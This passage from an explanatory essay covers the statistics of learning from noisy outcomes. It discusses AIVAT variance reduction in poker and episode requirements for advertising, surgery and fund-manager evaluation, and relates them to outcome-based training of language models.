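for some fixed number c. The subtracted part averages zero, so the expected result stays the same. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the variance for the best choice of c. It is 1 − r² times the original variance, where r is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the episodes, and one of 0.95 saves about nine-tenths.

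Poker researchers developed this idea because poker results are noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

The AIVAT method needs a value estimate, a function that guesses how many chips each position is worth to a player. For each card in a finished hand, AIVAT calculates the position's estimated value for every card that could have come up and averages these values using the known probabilities. It subtracts the estimated value for the card that did come up from this average, then adds the difference to the player's winnings. A lucky card therefore lowers the corrected result, and an unlucky one raises it.

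Suppose the next card is equally likely to be good or bad, and the estimated values are +10 chips for a good card and −10 for a bad one, so the average is zero. If the good card comes up and the player wins 12 chips, the corrected result is 12 + (0 − 10) = 2. If the bad card comes up and the player loses 7, the corrected result is −7 + (0 + 10) = 3. The correction reduces the difference between the two results from 19 chips to 1.

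Good poker players also choose some of their actions at random, to avoid being predictable. If the evaluators know a player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, AIVAT can treat the player's actions as chance events, like the deal of the cards. It compares the estimated value of the action taken with the average for all the actions the player might have taken.

AIVAT also uses the player's hidden cards. An opponent who can't see them would have acted the same way if the player had made the same bets with different cards. AIVAT therefore replaces the actual result with an average over all the hands the player could have held. It weights each hand by the probability that the player would receive it and bet that way. The opponent's strategy can remain unknown because it multiplies every term in the average by the same factor, which cancels out.

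Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em played by a program against a copy of itself. MIVAT, an earlier method, corrects only for the cards.

| Method | Standard deviation (chips per hand) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual winnings | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT and averaging over hidden cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

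AIVAT cut the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2, and therefore the number of hands needed by a factor of 10. The reduction was about the same against a much stronger opponent. Some noise remained because AIVAT can't correct for the random choices of an opponent whose strategy is unknown, and because the value estimates were rough. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the technique worked even better in the evaluation of DeepStack, another poker program.

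### Why the value estimate can be wrong but the probabilities can't

Suppose the value estimates in the two-card example are badly wrong, at +30 and −10 chips. Their average is +10, so the correction is −20 after the good card and +20 after the bad one. Since the cards are equally likely, the corrections still average zero. This is true for any pair of estimates, because AIVAT adds the average estimate and subtracts the estimate for the card dealt, and the two are equal on average. Poor estimates therefore don't change the expected result, but they can increase the noise.

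Wrong probabilities do cause bias. Suppose the estimates are +10 and −10 again, but the good card actually comes up 60% of the time, while the evaluators assume 50%. The correction is −10 in 60% of hands and +10 in 40%, so the corrected results understate the player's winnings by an average of 2 chips per hand. Playing more hands doesn't remove this error. AIVAT can avoid it because the rules of poker fix the probability of every card.

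Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands at tables with five human players. Kim and Sandholm list the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Before correction, Pluribus lost an average of 70 per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, it won 48 per hand, with a standard error of 25. Reaching that precision without the correction would have taken about 124,000 hands.

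The corrected average is 1.9 standard errors above zero. If Pluribus only broke even, a result that high would occur about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was the better player, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

The reduction depended on knowing Pluribus's strategy, which is not public, so Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards when they analysed the same hands. The standard error fell only from 88 to 85 with one value estimate and rose to 99 with another, which they had trained on relatively few hands. They brought it down to 75 by giving less weight to hands where the value estimate was uncertain. Such weights can introduce bias if they are related to the results, but Kim and Sandholm estimated this bias at only about 3.

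The value estimate must also be fixed before anyone sees the hands. The corrections average zero over all the cards that could come up, but someone who already knows the cards can choose estimates that push the corrections in one direction. Kim and Sandholm demonstrated this by fitting the value estimate to the Pluribus data. When they minimised the variance, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2,000 per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting other estimates, they could make each player appear to have either won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance both ways.

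Few tasks outside games and simulations have known probabilities for every random event, but a simpler correction is sometimes possible. In a randomised medical trial, doctors can measure how ill each patient is before treatment and subtract the predicted effect of that severity from the patient's result. They don't need to know the average severity in the wider population, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected severity. If severity has a correlation of 0.5 with the result, the trial needs about a quarter fewer patients.

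The correction must include only factors that neither the treatment nor the doctor could have influenced. For instance, if one surgeon's methods prevent infections after operations, subtracting the effect of infections as if they were bad luck would remove part of the difference that the trial is meant to measure.

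## Which judgment tasks are within reach

We can judge whether a model could master a task through outcome training by comparing an estimate of how many episodes the task requires with the number of independent outcomes that exist. Both numbers are rough, but requirements range from two graded answers to hundreds of millions of episodes, so even a rough comparison is often enough to answer the question.

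### Estimating the requirement

The starting point is the two-option formula, which at δ = 0.05 comes to about

21 × σ²/Δ²

episodes. σ and Δ only have to be in the same unit, so dollars work as well as a 0-to-1 scale. Four features of the task then change the result.

| Feature of the task | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| The grader makes random errors | Use the gap and the variance of the recorded outcomes |
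| There are many situations | Multiply by the number of unrelated situations or, if one rule covers them all, by roughly the number of adjustable weights in the rule |
| Several decisions lead to one result | Use the effect of a single decision on the final result as Δ |
| One option appears in only a share p of episodes | Multiply by 1/(4p(1 − p)) |

The last multiplier is 1 if the learner tries both options equally often and 250 if it tries one of them once in 1,000 episodes. As with the chain of 20 doses, the horizon needs no separate multiplier. If every step has to be right, the success rate of whole episodes matters instead.

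Suppose a company wants to know which of two interview methods is better at finding employees who stay for at least two years, and that 60% stay after a structured interview and 55% after an informal one. If the same method is better for every kind of job and the company uses both equally often, the formula gives about 2,070 hires. At 500 hires a year, that takes about four years, plus two more to see whether the last hires stay. If the company fills ten kinds of job and the better method may differ between them, it needs 20,700 hires. If managers also use structured interviews for only 10% of hires, it needs 57,600, which would take 115 years.

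The gap is the hardest number to supply because it is what the learner is trying to find out. If the guess is double the true gap, the estimated number of episodes will be a quarter of what is needed. It is safer to use the smallest gap worth finding. The result then shows whether the existing outcomes could reveal a gap of that size.

### Many attempts, one outcome

A language model can make thousands of attempts at the same case, but their grades may all depend on a single real-world result. If the model writes 50 investment recommendations about one company and the company goes bankrupt, the same bad luck affects all 50 grades.

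Let n be the number of cases, m the number of attempts at each, and ρ the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same case. The average of all n × m results then has variance

(σ²/(n × m)) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Without shared luck, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/(n × m), so every attempt counts as a separate outcome. If the attempts share all their luck, ρ is 1 and the variance is σ²/n, so only the cases count. In between, the attempts are worth as much as

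n × m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes, which can never exceed n/ρ. With 100 companies, 50 recommendations for each and ρ = 0.8, the 5,000 attempts are worth 124 independent outcomes. A million attempts per company would be worth 125.

Extra attempts at the same case help to compare answers, because shared luck can cancel out. In programming there is hardly any luck, so each attempt gives real evidence about how good its answer is. In forecasting, the shared luck decides which answer looks better. If an event with a 30% probability happens, the highest forecast gets the best score, whether there are four forecasts or 400. Both sets push the model towards a higher forecast, and the extra attempts add no evidence about whether 30% was right.

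The same luck can also affect different cases. If a bank makes 10,000 loans in one year, any two results might have a correlation of only 0.01 because all borrowers depend on the same economy. The loans are then worth about 99 independent outcomes for estimating how risky lending is in general, by the same formula with the year as a single case. They are worth much more for comparing two lending rules in the same year, provided the economy affects both rules equally.

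Automatically generated questions can also depend on the same event. One template in Han and colleagues' *FutureWorld* produces questions about whether a city's highest temperature will fall within a certain range, so a question about 84 to 85 degrees and one about 86 to 87 degrees depend on the same thermometer reading. The system therefore groups questions with similar wording and keeps one from each group, which reduces about 2,050 questions a day to 500. Questions with different wording can still depend on the same election or storm.

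### What published training runs had to learn from

The training experiments in earlier sections differ much more in the number of separate outcomes than in the number of attempts.

| Training run | Separate problems or events | Graded attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Plesner and colleagues | 374 | about 197,000 |
| Coding, Rad and colleagues | 10,239 | about 164,000 |
| Live forecasting, Han and colleagues | about 2,600 | about 10,300 per model |
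| Forecasting, Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 7,076 | several per event |
| Forecasting, Turtel and colleagues (2025) | about 110,000 | several per event |

In the live forecasting run, each model made four attempts at every question. If the scores of those four attempts had a correlation of 0.9, the 10,300 attempts provided about as much information as 2,800 independent outcomes. Han and colleagues also mention a 2026 run in which Jeen, Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 resolved questions.

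Even the largest of these collections would be small for a decision with bandit feedback. With 110,000 independent outcomes and σ = 0.5, a learner could detect a gap of about 0.007 between two options in one kind of situation. If the same outcomes were spread over 1,000 unrelated situations, the learner could detect only gaps above about 0.22. With 2,600 outcomes, the smallest detectable gap in a single situation is 0.045. Forecasters do better because each outcome can be used to score every possible forecast.

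Time also limits the supply of outcomes. *FutureWorld* gets about 320 usable outcomes a day, so collecting 110,000 would take about 11 months. Its questions resolve by the next day, but many important judgments, such as whether to hire someone or approve a drug, take years to produce a result. A learner can wait for many of these results in parallel, but it can't learn from them until they arrive. In the earlier example, good behaviour that started at one in 1,000 episodes took about 38 rounds of training to become common, which would take 38 years if each round required a one-year wait.

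Long tasks also take a lot of compute to attempt. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the figure Ord uses for a long task, then one attempt at each of 110,000 cases takes 110 billion tokens. Making 16 attempts at each case takes 16 times as many tokens but adds no real-world results.

### Does advertising pay?

The return on advertising is hard to measure, even though large companies can run experiments on millions of people. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

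*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows why with a representative retail campaign. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and half of any extra sales is profit, so a 25% return requires an extra $0.35 of sales per person. Over the campaign's two weeks, sales average $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

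Researchers often judge such an experiment by its *t-statistic*, the measured effect divided by its standard error. They usually treat a value of about 2 as the minimum for a convincing result. If 2 million people take part and half of them see the ads, the expected t-statistic for a 25% return is 3.3, which is enough to show that the ads had some effect on sales.

Finding out whether the ads are worth their price is much harder. The difference between a 10% return and breaking even is 1.4 cents of profit per person, while individual profits have a standard deviation of $37.50. Detecting that difference takes 152 million people by the two-option formula. Lewis and Rao get 258 million because they require an expected t-statistic of 3, compared with about 2.3 in the formula. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in return takes about 610 million people even by the formula, more than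 the population of the United States.

The actual experiments were somewhat more precise, partly because the analysis took earlier purchases into account, but the median retail campaign would still have to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. For new accounts at financial firms, the factor is 1,241, because a customer either opens a lucrative account or brings in nothing. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

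Experiments that are too small also exaggerate the gap when their results are significant. With 200,000 people and a true return of 25%, about a quarter of experiments would pass a one-sided test for any effect on sales. Those that pass overstate the effect by at least 58%, since a smaller estimate would not have passed. A company that used such an estimate to size its next experiment would include at most 40% of the people it needed.

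Ordinary sales records can't replace experiments here, because companies show ads to people who are already likely to buy. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad has to persuade one viewer in 6,000 to break even. If the viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than other people, that difference would be 600 times the ad's effect. As with biased grading, a longer record doesn't remove the error.

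Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. If firms could learn from results how much to advertise, similar firms should end up with similar budgets. The differences are therefore consistent with poor feedback, but they don't prove it is the cause. Lewis and Rao's estimates come from large, established advertisers and may not apply to small firms or new products, where an ad can have a much larger effect.

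### Can death rates identify a bad hospital?

Hospitals have far fewer cases than advertisers, but the differences between hospitals may also be larger. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations it would take to detect that a hospital's death rate was twice the national rate, then counted how many American hospitals perform that many operations in three years.

| Operation | Operations needed | Hospitals that perform enough |
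|---|---|---|
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 64 | 33% |
| Removal of part of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Children's heart surgery | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Heart bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

These numbers are close to the bound from the evidence per try. The national average is known, so the learner needs results only from the hospital being judged. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 55 operations for craniotomy, which has an average death rate of 10.7%, and about 2,280 for hip replacement, which has a rate of 0.3%. As with procedures C and D, the number of deaths matters more than the number of operations. An average hospital would have about seven deaths in 64 craniotomies and about eight in 2,668 hip replacements.

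Most differences in surgical judgment probably have a smaller effect than doubling the death rate. If a hospital's death rate for craniotomy were only 20% above average, the bound would rise from 55 operations to about 1,170.

Individual surgeons have even shorter records. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the results that the National Health Service in England began to publish in 2013. The median surgeon had 55 colon cancer operations on record over three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. With so few cases, a surgeon whose patients died at three times that rate would have only about a 20% chance of standing out. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations. For thyroid surgery, where fewer than one patient in 1,000 dies, a whole career would probably include too few operations to reveal even a death rate five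 times as high.

A perfect record can therefore mean very little. According to MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure*, hospitals that had reported no deaths for an operation later had death rates close to those of other hospitals. For pancreatic cancer surgery, their later death rate was higher, at 11.2% compared with 8.7% at other hospitals. The hospitals with no reported deaths had performed fewer operations, so they were more likely to have had none by chance.

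### Telling a skilled fund manager from a lucky one

Investors often measure a fund manager's skill by the *information ratio*. Goodwin's *The Information Ratio* (1998) recommends its simplest form, the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. For yearly returns, the expected t-statistic is this ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a ratio of 0.5. According to a table in IFA's *Paradox of Skill*, such a manager needs a 16-year record for a t-statistic of 2. With an average excess return of 1% and the same standard deviation, the manager needs 64 years.

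Sixteen years are still not enough to be confident, because a manager with an expected t-statistic of 2 has only an even chance of scoring above 2. The bound at δ = 0.05 gives about 21 years. Using monthly returns doesn't reduce the number of years needed. There are 12 times as many results, but the average excess return is 12 times smaller while the standard deviation is only about 3.5 times smaller, so a year provides the same amount of evidence.

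Making more independent decisions per year reveals skill sooner. Morgan Stanley's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* compares managers to a casino, which has a tiny advantage on each bet but is almost certain to profit over a million bets. If the manager with a ratio of 0.5 makes 100 independent decisions a year, the ratio for one decision is 0.05. A trader with the same skill per decision who makes 10,000 independent decisions a year has a yearly ratio of 5 and reaches a t-statistic of 2 in about two months. But 10,000 purchases of shares that rise and fall together count as far fewer than 10,000 independent decisions.

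Morgan Stanley also lists the ratios of nearly 1,900 American share funds over three years. The average was −0.20, and the top quarter of the funds averaged 0.87. If every fund had a true ratio of −0.20, luck alone would give the top quarter an average of about 0.53. The rest could come from skill or from a shared investment style that happened to do well in those years. An investor who picks the best of 1,900 records can also mistake luck for skill, because about 43 funds would have a t-statistic above 2 even if every fund's expected return only matched its benchmark's.

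The next table compares these cases with a coding task. The bound is for δ = 0.05 in every row.

| Task | Bound | Published requirement | Outcomes that exist | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between a program that works and one that fails | 2 graded answers | None | 16 answers per problem in the experiment by Rad and colleagues | Tests can miss errors |
| Detect a doubled death rate for craniotomy | 55 operations | 64, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer | Enough at a third of hospitals | Some hospitals treat sicker patients |
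| Detect a doubled death rate for hip replacement | 2,280 operations | 2,668, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer | Enough at fewer than 1% of hospitals | The national death rate is only 0.3%, so small errors in it matter |
| Recognise a fund manager with a ratio of 0.5 | 21 years | 16 years for a t-statistic of 2, IFA | 3 years in Morgan Stanley's comparison | The manager's skill may change |
| Tell a 10% return on advertising from none | 152 million people | 61 times the median retail campaign, Lewis and Rao | About a million people in the median campaign | Campaigns vary widely, and the most precise would need to be only 7 times larger |

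The coding task is easy in the sense that grades quickly show which answer to a given problem is better. Learning to write good programs for new problems requires a base model that sometimes succeeds and training on many different problems. For the tasks in the last two rows, the learner would be unsure about a single yes-or-no decision even with all the outcomes in a typical record. Learning how the right decision varies from case to case would take many times more outcomes.

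### When the right answer changes

These estimates assume that old outcomes stay relevant, but customers' tastes, surgical techniques and markets all change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe the conflict between remembering and forgetting. A learner that uses only recent results has too few to average out luck, but one that also uses old results may learn something that is no longer true.

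A short calculation shows how far this limits learning. Let the expected reward of each option change by at most v per episode. The average of the last n results has a random error of about σ/√n, and the oldest of these results can be out of date by as much as vn. A longer record reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal at

n = (σ/v)^(2/3),

and each is then

(σ²v)^(1/3).

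The smallest detectable gap is about this size however long the learner trains, because results older than this do more harm than good.

If success rates on a website that recommends products can change by 0.01 every 1,000 episodes, then v = 0.00001. With σ = 0.5, the learner should use roughly the last 1,360 results, and the smallest detectable gap is on the order of 0.014. But the formula leaves out constants. If two options may drift in opposite directions, a learner that compares recent averages and wants 95% confidence does best with about 2,400 episodes, and it can reliably detect only gaps above about 0.07. In a stable world, 53,000 episodes would be enough to detect a gap of 0.01, but here the success rates could change by 0.53 in that time.

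Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can escape this kind of limit. They compare a learner with an ideal one that always knows which option is currently best. Over T episodes with K options and a total change of V, the learner loses at least on the order of

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If the change continues at a steady rate v per episode, then V = vT and the loss per episode is (K × v)^(1/3), which doesn't shrink as T grows. For the website with two options, this loss is 0.027. It differs from the 0.014 in the short calculation only because the bound has K where that calculation has σ².

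Their proof uses a world where one option is slightly better than the others for a period, and then a new best option is drawn at random. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives the length of each period and the size of the lead. With the website's numbers, the best option can change every 2,700 episodes and leads by 0.027. Detecting a lead of that size with 95% confidence takes about 7,200 episodes, so the best option usually changes before the learner has identified it.

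*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) adds the effect of luck to this bound. For steady change, one part of the loss per episode grows as (K × σ² × v)^(1/3), the same form as in the short calculation. Another part grows as √(K × v) and remains even if outcomes involve no luck, because a learner has to keep checking whether the options it abandoned have improved. For the website, this second part is about 0.0045, leaving out constants. Zhang also proves that a suitable method comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound if it knows in advance how much the rewards can vary and change.

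Slower change helps only a little, since reducing v a thousandfold lowers the detectable gap tenfold. But v is the change per episode rather than per year, so in the same market, a website with a thousand times as many visitors has a thousandth of the v and can detect smaller gaps. Predictable changes do less harm. If tastes vary with the season, the learner can treat the season as part of the situation.

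Fund managers are at the other extreme, with one result a year. If a manager's true information ratio can change by 0.05 a year, the best record to use is about 13 years long, and an investor can reliably recognise only managers with a ratio of nearly 1 or more. No track record would then be enough to recognise a manager with a ratio of 0.5.

### Skill that comes from elsewhere

A task with a high bound may still be within reach if the bound comes from a worst-case formula such as HSA/ε², because the real task may be far easier. The bound for advertising is less likely to overstate the difficulty, because its gap corresponds to a realistic return and its noise comes from actual sales records.

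A learner may not need noisy outcomes at all. A language model reads medical textbooks and market histories before it trains on outcomes, and it can practise careful reasoning on mathematics and programming, where grades are reliable. If what it learns this way carries over to hiring or investment, the number of hiring outcomes it trains on will be a poor predictor of how well it makes hiring decisions.

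There is some evidence that skill carries over between related tasks. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2006), in *Are Mortality Rates for Different Operations Related?*, studied 11 high-risk operations and found that hospitals with low death rates for one tend to have low rates for others. A hospital's results for one operation can therefore help to judge its performance on another, which reduces the number of cases needed for each. Han and colleagues trained their models only on yes-or-no questions, then tested them for five days on a mix that also included questions with several possible answers or a numerical answer. All three models improved, but the test had at most 50 questions a day, and all were forecasts of the near future. Better hiring decisions from a model trained on programming would be much stronger evidence.

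Skill transferred from textbooks or programming is consistent with the bounds, because it was not learned from the noisy outcomes. Those outcomes still limit how well anyone can check that the skill carried over. If a model's hiring decisions succeed 55% of the time and a manager's succeed 50% of the time, it takes about 2,120 hires to confirm that the model is better, wherever its skill came from.

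Checking a policy nevertheless takes far fewer episodes than learning one. Finding the better of two options in each of 1,000 unrelated situations took 2.12 million episodes at a gap of 0.05. Confirming that a finished policy is better by 0.05 on average takes only 2,120, because results from all the situations count towards the same comparison. The outcomes available for a task can therefore be enough to test a policy developed some other way, even when they are too few to train one.

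But a good average can hide serious faults. A model that is 0.06 better than a manager in 95% of cases and 0.14 worse in the other 5% is still 0.05 better overall. Finding the fault takes about 270 episodes of the affected kind, or about 5,400 in total, provided the evaluators know which cases to examine. If the fault affects one case in 10,000, the total rises to about 2.7 million.

Evaluators can also use signals that occur more often than the final outcome. Harrison and colleagues recommend judging surgeons by complications, patients' ability to function and other common results, and using deaths, which are rare, only to compare whole hospitals. Such signals can greatly reduce the number of cases needed if they reflect good decisions. But some of them improve, as survival rates do, when a surgeon avoids difficult patients.

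Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that human experts acquire reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to be predictable and they have enough opportunity to learn its regularities. Both conditions often hold for experienced firefighters and nurses, but not for people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is reliable.

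Their conditions correspond closely to the quantities in the bounds. A regular environment has a low ratio of noise to gap, and the opportunity to learn depends on the number of episodes and the quality of the feedback. Someone who makes 20 similar decisions a week sees about 1,000 results a year. If they learn only from those results and try both options equally often, the bounds imply that they would need roughly six months to detect a gap of 0.10, two years for 0.05 and 53 years for 0.01. Firefighters can learn faster because they see within minutes how a fire responds to each decision, which is closer to a grade for every step than to a single result at the end.
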